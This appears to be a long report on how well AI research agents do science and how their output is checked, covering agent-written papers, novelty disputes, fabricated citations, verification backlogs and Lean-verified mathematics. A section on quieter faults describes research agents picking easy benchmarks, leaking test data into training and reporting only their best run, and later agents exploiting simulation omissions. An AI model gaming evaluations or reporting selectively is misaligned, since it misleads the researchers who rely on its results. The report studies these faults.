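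The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for the language model and access to powerful computers for the experiments. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables of data could detect that new data differ from the data it had been given before.

| | Personas | Tables of data |
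|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Both overall scores are clear rejections, but the agents did the practical work well. They searched the literature, fixed crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Before the test, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

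The agents' scientific judgement was much worse. They began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the original researchers started with, but rejected them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas had planned to spend 42 hours exploring different approaches, but settled on one after five hours. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

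In the paper on tables, the agent designed six measures to look for warning signs inside the model. None gave an advantage, so the agent concluded that the model's internal workings offered nothing useful. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Simple probability supports his criticism. Even if 39% of all possible measures worked, six picked at random would all fail about 5% of the time. The agent hadn't picked its six at random, but they couldn't represent everything someone might try.

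Feedback didn't help much. The agents sent drafts to another AI agent for review, and in 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. Its reviews contained many of the objections the human experts later raised, mixed in with minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to design a better experiment. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents finished with more than half their credit unspent.

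The judges knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. That probably didn't decide the outcome, since the agents' own reviewer also rejected both papers. The small sample is a more serious limitation, because two questions, both in machine learning, aren't enough to estimate a failure rate for research in general. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, in OpenAI's own software, and saw nearly all the same problems. They plan to test later models, including Claude Opus 5.

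### Invented results and quieter faults

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a better story. The agents dropped attractive early claims when the evidence contradicted them. In one case, repeating an experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the main finding, until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Both agents did reach poor conclusions, but a reader of the paper could see that the tests were small.

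Other faults are harder to see in a finished paper. *The more you automate, the less you see* uses experiments to isolate four of them in AI systems that do machine-learning research. An agent may choose an easy benchmark (a standard set of test problems) over a harder one that would expose a weakness. It may let information from the test get into training (data leakage), so that the program has in effect seen the answers. It may also use a measure of success that doesn't fit the task, or run several versions and report the one that happened to do best on the test. The researchers found several of these faults in two openly available systems, with varying severity.

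These faults don't require intent to deceive, and human researchers commit all of them. Reporting only the best version is like picking the best of 384 wells, because the winner may have been lucky. A paper that describes only that version looks the same as a paper about a program that works. Without the second analysis, no one would have noticed the Robin disagreement over ripasudil either, because a 7.5-fold increase is an ordinary result.

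Errors about the literature, such as the misreadings of papers in the nitrogen-removal project, are easier to find, but a reader who trusts the summary will not open the cited paper to check.

Newer models may make fewer of these errors, though the evidence comes mostly from their developers. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude Opus 5 received a contract laboratory's raw chemical measurements and a two-sentence prompt, and finished two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes. Its hydrogen counts matched the laboratory's, and it calculated a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. This discrepancy is much smaller than the one over ripasudil, but the task was well defined and had standard methods, and an agent that measures purity well may still misjudge what a result means.

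Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* claims that current models analyse biological data about as well as human experts, and that the latest ones solved many problems that a panel of experts couldn't. A model can match the experts and still give wrong answers, because the experts failed on some of the problems too. The comparison also doesn't show how many of the model's answers a laboratory would have to throw away.

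### What Co-Scientist could already have read

A correct hypothesis may already be known to science, or it may be new but only a small advance. The best-known case involves José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London who studies pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria in protein shells, much as viruses do. A shell needs a tail to get into a cell, and the tail determines which bacteria it can enter. Penadés wanted to know how the same pieces of DNA had ended up in very different species.

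After years of work on the problem, Penadés's group had found, in experiments it had not yet published, that the shells can pick up tails from different viruses, which lets them enter different bacteria. In early 2025, Penadés put the question to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned several hypotheses, and the one it ranked highest matched his group's finding.

Co-Scientist had no access to the unpublished experiments, but Penadés's group had given it a 2023 paper along with the question. The paper showed that these pieces of DNA make their own shells but take their tails from viruses. At the time, the group thought the DNA could only use tails from a virus in the same cell. The new finding was that it can also pick up tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist therefore had to extend a known mechanism to explain a pattern described in the question. Penadés has acknowledged that the parts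 of the answer were already in print, in different places.

That still took some reasoning. Penadés's group had the same papers and took much longer, partly because it was also doing the experiments to test the idea. A fair comparison would count only the time people needed to think of the hypothesis. One match also can't show how often Co-Scientist would succeed. A better test would be to give it 50 questions with unpublished answers, chosen before anyone saw its output, and count how often its first hypothesis was right.

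Kosmos raises a similar problem. The Kosmos paper presents three discoveries that match earlier human findings. Two of those findings were unpublished or appeared after the language models were trained. The third was already in print, and the Kosmos paper says only that the system didn't read that earlier paper during its run. The models might have absorbed the result during training, so Kosmos could have remembered part of the answer.

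Robin's novelty claim is also narrower than it first appears. In the preprint's abstract, Ghareeb and colleagues say that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. In the discussion, they add that others had suggested the same class of drugs for the wet form of the disease, and that one of the papers Robin found had shown Y-27632 improving the swallowing that Robin had proposed increasing. Robin therefore made a useful connection between published results, as it was designed to do, but this is a smaller achievement than finding a new mechanism.

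### Who discovered the enzyme system?

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company called it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The viral DNA contained a repeating pattern next to the gene for one such enzyme. The pattern was a little like the repeats in CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing.

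Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a very large DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed the repeats. Anthropic said its scientists had given only high-level direction, and that this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

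Nobody yet knows what ART does. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results, which had not been peer reviewed, interesting but preliminary and pointed out that they don't demonstrate gene editing. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme. The company claimed that the repeating pattern beside the enzyme was new, as was the idea that the two form a system.

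A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying these enzymes for four years. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says that more than a year earlier they had identified the associated RNA molecules and protein, which Anthropic describes as Claude's key contribution. They had not published any of this work. Mestre told CNN that the two findings were essentially the same.

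Mestre had also used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. The Insider's Russian-language article *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that he had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material and that Claude was therefore partly following his own work.

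Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It said Claude had not trained on any user transcripts and that Anthropic's molecular biology team had no access to them. NDTV notes there is no established evidence that the company used Mestre's unpublished work.

The two accounts are compatible on several points. Mestre's group may well have known about the system first, and Anthropic may still be right that nobody had published it. Anthropic says the AI found data from a 2022 experiment by itself. According to The Insider, Mestre says his group analysed the same data. If so, it wouldn't be surprising if both noticed the same pattern independently.

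Dated drafts from Copenhagen could show what Mestre's group knew and when, but not how Claude arrived at its result. To find that out, outsiders would need to examine the training data, or repeat the search with a model trained before Mestre shared his findings. They would also need the exact prompts. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's scientists did not describe these, so it is hard to judge how much direction "high-level" involved.

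A literature search could not have resolved this in advance, because Mestre's work was unpublished. Unpublished research is a particular problem for novelty claims by AI companies, because their customers include many of the scientists working on the same questions. Even if a company never trains on what these customers write, it may have trouble convincing them of that. Mestre has since announced that he is moving to other AI models.

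### Why there is no single error rate

These results can't be combined into one meaningful figure for how often research agents are wrong, because a failed drug, a wrong sentence and a rejected paper are different things. A rejected paper may contain hundreds of correct sentences. Two of Co-Scientist's five leukaemia drugs failed, as did one of its three liver drugs. Scientists refuted 21 of 102 Kosmos statements, and reviewers rejected both papers by Claude Opus 4.8. Pooling these results gives a failure rate of 23% (26 of 112), while averaging the four separate rates gives 48%.

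The models also differ, and some are old for this field. The methods of checking ranged from experiments on cells in a dish to reviews by scientists of work on their own question, and in the leukaemia test people had removed most of the suggestions beforehand. A laboratory that wants to know how often its agent is wrong would have to check a sample of that agent's output on the laboratory's own kind of problem. The table gives the date of each test or of its first publication, where known.

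| What people tested | System and date | Who or what judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs for leukaemia, chosen by people from the AI's suggestions | Co-Scientist, 2025 | Cell tests | 2 of 5 failed |
| Drugs for liver fibrosis | Co-Scientist, 2025 | Tests in laboratory-grown tissue | 1 of 3 failed; both of the human expert's failed |
| Size of ripasudil's effect | Robin, May 2025 | A human analysis of the same data | 7.5-fold according to the agent, 1.75-fold according to the person |
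| Data-analysis statements | Kosmos, November 2025 | Scientists, using their own analysis | 8 of 55 refuted (15%) |
| Literature statements | Kosmos, November 2025 | Scientists, using published papers | 5 of 28 refuted (18%) |
| Synthesis statements | Kosmos, November 2025 | Scientists, using both | 8 of 19 refuted (42%) |
| Complete research papers | Claude Opus 4.8, mid-2026 | Authors of unpublished papers on the same questions | 2 of 2 rejected |
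| Purity of a chemical sample | Claude Opus 5, 2026 | Anthropic, against a contract laboratory's result | 96.4% according to the agent, 96.33% according to the laboratory |
| Match with an unpublished hypothesis | Co-Scientist, early 2025 | The scientist who had the answer | 1 of 1 matched, with a closely related paper supplied |

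## Are results piling up faster than they can be checked?

Nobody knows whether laboratory results are piling up faster than they can be checked. To find out, we would need to know how many claims researchers produce, how many of those somebody checks, how long the checks take, and how many errors survive them. Databases count papers, which are only a rough substitute for claims. No general register shows which published reactions or materials another laboratory has tried to reproduce, and the delay is public only in individual cases, such as the two years before the A-Lab's correction. Among surviving errors, researchers have counted invented references most thoroughly, because a computer can look up whether a cited paper exists.

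Evidence from publishing shows that the number of papers is growing quickly in some fields and that reviewers miss errors they could have found with a search engine. It provides much weaker evidence about whether false experimental results are also increasing.

### More papers, mostly written at desks

arXiv, a server where researchers post preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, the most in its history. In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, Contaldi (2026) finds that submissions grew by about 9% a year for three decades and then sped up twice. The first change, in 2022, came from the boom in AI research. The second came between December 2025 and February 2026, shortly after companies released models that could work on their own for long periods. Since then, papers outside computer science have run 17% above their earlier trend.

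Mathematics grew the most, from 3,945 papers in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. Fields that depend on experiments or observations grew less. Astrophysics was 9% above its trend, and quantitative biology was 12% below. Within particle physics, year-over-year growth in theorists' papers rose from 4% in 2025 to 22% in the first nine months of 2026, while growth in experimentalists' papers slowed from 14% to 11%. (Measured against their earlier trends, the two groups look alike, but the trend for experimentalists is noisy.) Faster growth in theory is what one would expect if agents can finish work at a desk but can't run a particle detector. arXiv therefore offers little evidence that experimental results are piling up, although it also contains little of the chemistry and biology that robots now do.

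The timing suggests that agents caused the second change but doesn't prove it, and submission counts can't show which papers agents helped write or whether those papers are any good. Contaldi used an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 for his own paper. It retrieved the data, did the statistics and drafted the text in under four hours, work he estimates would have taken him at least a week.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that scientists who start using language models to draft papers post 24% to 89% more of them. Contaldi notes a serious problem with how the estimate dates adoption, which is by the first month in which a detector flags one of the scientist's abstracts. Someone who posts four papers in a month gives the detector four chances, so the recorded adoption date will tend to fall in a busy month even if the model has no effect. The same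 paper also reports that complex writing used to go with better research and that language models have reversed this, so editors can no longer use good prose as a quick sign of a careful author.

The number of papers can grow without a larger share of them being wrong. If one paper in ten is wrong both before and after output doubles, a reader who picks a paper at random is no more likely to get a wrong one. But there are twice as many wrong papers to find, and if the number of reviewers hasn't changed, each paper gets half as much of their time.

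### References to papers that don't exist

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Even before language models, a small and steady share had no match in the databases because of misprints or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the rise above that level as invented references. By August 2025, these made up 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science and law. For all of 2025, they estimated 146,932 invented references across four collections. Most affected papers had only a few among genuine ones, which suggests that many authors accept some of a model's suggestions without looking them up.

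Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues found the same trend in biomedicine, but far smaller numbers, in an audit published in *The Lancet*. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025, and to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) gives the audit's total as 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many invented references for a single month in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers.

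The two groups counted different things. Topaz's group used AI to separate fabricated references from formatting slips such as shortened titles, and may have missed some convincing fakes. The other estimate covers the whole rise in references that can't be found, some of which may have an innocent explanation. The true number in biomedicine is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten or more, but both groups found a steep increase.

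Conference papers also contain invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 of them in 53 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Those papers were about 1% of the ones scanned, and each had been through three to five reviewers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed only 30 invented references, in 14 papers, and calls them relatively rare.

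An invented reference shows that the authors didn't open the source, and they may have left other things unchecked too. Their result may still be correct, since people can run an experiment carefully and be careless with the bibliography. Checking references would not have caught the A-Lab's errors, which were in its X-ray analysis.

These audits are best at measuring how well the existing checks work. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who aren't supposed to check reference lists. The group also followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references through to journal publication, and estimates that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Some of these may be real works missing from the databases, which nobody would have had a reason to remove. Still, peer review seems to catch few of these errors,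 though looking up a reference is far easier than repeating an experiment.

### Limits, bans and tired reviewers

Preprint servers have mostly responded by restricting what people can submit. In late October 2025, arXiv began requiring computer scientists to get reviews and position papers through peer review before posting them. According to The Decoder, arXiv had never officially accepted such papers, but moderators used to let them through. SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that the pause was meant partly to take pressure off the moderators.

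By May 2026, arXiv had also announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output without checking it. TechSpot reports that authors may still use language models but take full responsibility for everything in the paper. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) reports doubts that a site as large as arXiv can enforce the ban. *Nature*'s news team estimated that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 probably contain invalid AI-generated references, and several publishers told the team they were trying out or building screening tools.

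Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person only two new submissions a month. It blamed the surge in submissions partly on a few people who submit very large numbers of papers. But in mathematics, Contaldi attributes two-thirds of the growth to an increase in the number of authors, and the limit could have affected fewer than a quarter of the September papers, because only those had an author with three or more papers that month. By 23 October, arXiv had received 14% more papers than in all of October 2025.

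These rules try to reduce the number of papers that need checking, but they don't add reviewers to check the rest. There is little data on how short of reviewers science is. AI wrote an estimated 21% of the reviews at a major machine-learning conference in late 2025, according to a news report that Contaldi cites. That could be a sign that reviewers were overwhelmed, though they may just have been lazy.

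The number of potential reviewers can also grow, because authors review papers too. In mathematics, the number of distinct authors rose from 8,267 to 13,536 between the two Septembers. The number of papers more than doubled, but papers per author rose 27%, from 0.48 to 0.61. Using this ratio to measure the reviewing load assumes that the new authors are able and willing to review, which may be optimistic.

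### Could the gap grow 30,000-fold?

Mo makes the most dramatic forecast, building on work by METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. The length agents can handle had been doubling every seven months, and more recently every four. Mo assumes that agents' capabilities keep doubling at one of these rates while people's capacity to verify stays the same. Five years contain between eight and nine periods of seven months, or 15 periods of four months, so the gap between capability and verification would grow by a factor of between 2⁸ and 2¹⁵, or roughly 250 to 30,000.

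The arithmetic is correct, but the length of a task doesn't measure how many claims it produces. An agent that can work through a 40-hour problem instead of a one-hour one may still write only one paper. It might even write fewer papers than before if it uses the extra time to do each project properly.

The publication figures also don't match the forecast. If task length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. The number of arXiv papers outside computer science grew by 10% year over year in the first nine months of 2025 and by 28% in the same months of 2026. At 28% a year, the number would grow 3.4-fold in five years. Even mathematics papers, if their number doubled every year, would increase only 32-fold in that time, about an eighth of the forecast's lower end.

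The forecast is easier to defend if it counts raw candidates rather than published claims, since one agent can try thousands of configurations overnight. But nobody intends to check every configuration, so the assumption that human capacity is fixed would then matter less. Mo calls the forecast a simple extrapolation, and the paper's argument for better records of what agents do would still hold if the gap only tripled.

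Others make the more modest claim that the gap is widening. Google DeepMind believes this is true of most disciplines. In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) argue that science can now generate candidate discoveries faster than it can verify them. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that this is happening because the cost of one more hypothesis is falling towards zero, while the cost of testing it physically stays about the same unless somebody builds more laboratories. All three views are plausible, but they rest on expert judgement rather than a count of claims and checks.

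### Two hundred findings and forty checks

A made-up laboratory shows how quickly a backlog can form. Suppose its agents produce 200 candidate findings a month and its staff can check 40. After *t* months, the number waiting is

backlog = (200 − 40) × *t*

so the backlog grows by 160 a month and reaches 1,920 after a year. If the staff work through it in order, a finding that arrives at that point will wait four years. A second team of the same size doesn't solve the problem, because the backlog still grows by 120 a month. To stop the growth, the laboratory needs five times its original capacity, or far fewer candidates.

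Real laboratories, though, pick the most promising candidates to check and forget most of the others, rather than checking them in order of arrival. In the TEMPO project, 10,080 automated reactions led to one main claim and 28 reactions run by hand, and nobody needed to repeat the reactions in the thousands of wells where little had happened. If a quick test can discard 160 of the 200 candidates each month, the laboratory has no backlog.

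Tomašev and colleagues recommend using existing data and computer simulations for this kind of screening, but not as a replacement for experiments. Existing data can show that two things occur together without showing that one causes the other. Simulations leave things out, and agents are good at finding solutions that score well only because of those omissions. Screening this way also discards some ideas that would have worked. An unchecked candidate does little harm until someone publishes it or an agent uses it to plan the next experiment.

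### How many of the hits are true?

The share of positive results that are false depends heavily on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. If agents test 1,000 hypotheses and 2% are true, then 20 are true and 980 are false. A test with 80% power detects 80% of real effects, so it would find 16 of the true hypotheses. With a 5% false-positive rate, it would also pass 49 of the false ones. Only 16 of the 65 positive results, or about 25%, would be true.

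In general, if *p* is the share of hypotheses that are true, *w* is the power and *a* is the false-positive rate, then

share of hits that are true = *pw* ÷ (*pw* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

A second independent test of the 65 hits, which again passes 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, leaves about 13 true hits and two or three false ones. The table compares this with a set of better hypotheses, 10% of which are true.

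| | 2% true | 10% true |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses out of 1,000 | 20 | 100 |
| True hits after one test | 16 | 80 |
| False hits after one test | 49 | 45 |
| Share of hits that are true | 25% | 64% |
| True hits after a second test | 12.8 | 64 |
| False hits after a second test | 2.45 | 2.25 |
| Share of hits that are true | 84% | 97% |

If agents test 10,000 hypotheses instead of 1,000, and the hypotheses are equally good, the share of hits that are true stays the same, but there are ten times as many false hits. If the extra hypotheses are worse, the share falls. When the proportion of tested ideas that are right drops from 10% to 2%, a field's hits go from mostly true to mostly false, even if the experiments are just as good.

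The second test also takes fairly little work, since it covers 65 hypotheses instead of 1,000, but it loses about three of the 16 true hits. It has to be independent of the first test, and a repeat with the same contaminated bottle isn't. If half of the 49 false hits came from a flaw that both tests share, those would all pass again, and only about a third of the remaining hits would be true.

The 5% rate also assumes one analysis per hypothesis. If an agent tries five independent analyses of a false hypothesis and reports the best, it has about a 23% chance of a false positive. In the example with 2% true hypotheses, that would produce about 222 false positives. Even if the agent also found all 20 true hypotheses, only 8% of its positive results would be true. Analyses of the same data usually give similar results, so the actual increase in false positives would be smaller.

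In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) show how much freedom an agent has when it analyzes data. They gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other to find no connection. Both had to use methods an epidemiologist could defend, and both succeeded. The first found a statistically significant connection (*p* = 0.0006), and the second found none (*p* = 0.855).

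The two results conflict less than those numbers suggest. In the first analysis, depression scores fall by 0.0045 points for each extra unit of vitamin D. In the second, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.0050 to a rise of 0.0060, so it includes the first result. The second analysis is less precise and doesn't refute the first. The effect is also tiny on a questionnaire scored up to 27 points. Still, two readers who each saw only one of the papers would come away with different beliefs about vitamin D, and neither agent needed a new experiment to reach its result.

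### What happened when programmers doubled their output

In software, researchers have measured output, checks, delays and at least some of the errors together. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of changes that each engineer gets into the company's code. Ten months later, they had roughly done so. The share of proposed changes that the company accepted stayed about the same, and the share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly.

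This is the best evidence that output can double without an obvious loss of quality, but the company kept up partly by checking less. The total number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the number of changes per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%. If these baselines refer to the same period, roughly nine times as many changes a month now get no human review.

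The flat error rate also offers only limited reassurance. Developers undo a change when something breaks soon afterwards, but rare faults and code that is harder to maintain won't show up for years. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with heavy AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes, and the researchers can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case because it paid for unlimited use of the AI tools.

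Evidence from a wider sample is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations and finds that human review tends to decline as signs of automation increase. The review rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower than for others, but the gap disappears when contributors are weighted appropriately. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews, finds no sign that AI code review eliminates the problem of volume.

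Expecting the same from chemistry would be risky. After every change, a programmer can run thousands of automatic tests in minutes and undo a bad change in a few more minutes, but a chemist who builds on a wrong yield may lose weeks before suspecting the paper that reported it.

### Who is paying for more laboratories?

The forecast of a 30,000-fold gap doesn't include the experimental capacity that governments and companies are adding. Between them, Google DeepMind and the Oak Ridge roadmap list the main investments, but they give no budget for some projects.

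| Who | What | Sum | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation | A national network of automated laboratories | $100 million | Funding committed |
| United Kingdom | Materials Innovation Factory, a shared facility | £81 million | Already open |
| Google DeepMind | A biology laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London | Not given | Set up |
| Google DeepMind | Funding for independent scientists to test hypotheses from agents | Not given | Under way |
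| US government | Genesis Mission, which connects national laboratories with universities and the AI industry | Not given | Launched |
| Lila Sciences | Robotic laboratories | About $500 million raised | Little peer-reviewed evidence yet |
| Periodic Labs | Automated materials discovery | $300 million raised | Little peer-reviewed evidence yet |

The two start-ups have raised about eight times as much as the National Science Foundation has committed to its network. They may not spend that money on checking, because a robot that can repeat someone else's reaction can also run a new one, and investors want new materials and drugs. A company has little reason to test a competitor's published claim unless it plans to use the result. Google DeepMind's funding for independent scientists is the table's clearest example of money meant for verification, but it covers hypotheses from agents, including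 the company's own Co-Scientist, not the published literature.

Investment can make some checks much cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, so biologists can now routinely run a check they once couldn't afford. By contrast, the inflation-adjusted cost of each approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years. Much of that cost comes from clinical trials, which need human volunteers whom robots can't replace. If AI produces more treatments aimed at small groups of patients, each trial will have fewer people to recruit from.

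## Which checks can machines do?

More laboratories would help, but machines can also do some of the checking. How far people can rely on them depends on the kind of check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks formal proof first among the checks available to research agents, followed by tests that a computer can run and measurements of physical samples. It places a language model's opinion in the bottom group, along with human judgement.

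### How Lean accepts or rejects a proof

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language and skip steps that other experts can fill in. In a formal proof, the author writes out the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument in a language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic axioms, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

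For example, a proof can show that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice some whole number, so we can write the two numbers as 2*j* and 2*k*. The proof must then supply a whole number whose double is 2*j* + 2*k*. The kernel confirms that *j* + *k* works, but it would reject a proof that supplied *j* − *k*, because doubling that gives 2*j* − 2*k*. The kernel checks a 10,000-line proof the same way, whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

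Readers still have to watch for a few loopholes. Lean lets an author mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry". Authors can also add their own axioms, which could include the very statement they are supposed to prove. Both are easy to find, since a simple command lists everything a theorem depends on. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, came with a Lean proof of each result, and Quartz (2026) reports that the files contain no "sorry". The kernel could also have a bug, so programmers have written independent checkers, and Lean's website mentions a public benchmark that compares them.

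It is harder to check that the theorem is stated correctly. Lean checks the theorem as someone typed it, which may not be the one they had in mind. For example, Lean defines 2 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, because they can't be negative. An author who forgets this may state the wrong theorem and then give a valid proof of it. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them. Any claim about "every whole number greater than 5 and less than 3" is true, because there are no such numbers, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

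A mathematician therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, but not the proof. This can save a lot of work, since the manuscript for the ten August results runs to 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post about what such proofs guarantee. Ideally, someone who had no part in writing the statements would read them. OpenAI helped to formalise the ten proofs and takes responsibility for their correctness, but the same misunderstanding could affect both a formal statement and the company's own check of it.

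Formal checking can be fast compared with the research. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's claim that a model spent about 88 hours on a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Formalisation and verification took another 17 hours, or 16% of the total. Independent mathematicians still have to assess the result's assumptions and significance.

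### What happened to the 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, largely produced by an unreleased model. They are grouped into 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The published results include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is central to understanding which problems computers can't solve efficiently, even approximately.

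News accounts count the formal proofs in two ways. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reports that 162 of the 722 manuscripts (22%) have been verified in Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the share at about 42% of the main results. These figures can both be right because one is a share of manuscripts and the other a share of main results. If each family has one main result, 42% is about 156 results, so the two counts may describe mostly the same proofs. Either way, more than half of the main results had no formal proof.

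One obstacle is that a formal proof needs formal definitions of everything it mentions, and many advanced fields still lack some of them. Reservoir's *Tau Ceti* describes an attempt to build a large library of formal mathematics. AI systems write all of it, while people direct and review the plans.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three on 7 October because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Trying to formalise the argument should have exposed the error, since the kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, repairing some proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions.

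It's unclear who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says experts found the error, and cites Scientific American. If OpenAI found it, the audit worked but came after publication.

Outside mathematicians had confirmed little by late November. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs without Lean verification to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings. Infobae's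 later article of 29 November mentions no result that outsiders had confirmed.

The three withdrawals and 14 revisions affect 2.4% of the manuscripts, but the error rate is unknown because about half of the results came out without full verification, as a company representative acknowledged. Dividing the 372 families by the 4,000 problems gives 9%, but this isn't the model's success rate because OpenAI left out results it considered less significant. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Knowing how often the model produced a convincing but wrong proof would also help mathematicians judge how much to trust the proofs that Lean hasn't checked.

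The writing slows the human part of the job. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. With a formal proof, the colleague would at least know that the theorem is true, but not why it is true or whether somebody had proved it before.

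Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs. Mathematicians could then have started with the 162 manuscripts where they mainly needed to check what the theorem said and whether it was new.

### Two measurements of one product

To confirm that a white powder is the substance on the label, a machine needs measurements rather than a proof checker like Lean. The measurements are more reliable if two unrelated methods agree. Mass spectrometry and nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) work well together because each can detect errors that the other misses. NMR can usually reveal a group on the wrong nitrogen, which mass spectrometry can miss because the mass is unchanged. Mass spectrometry can reveal bromine in place of chlorine, which changes the mass by about 44 units but may leave the hydrogen NMR spectrum looking very similar.

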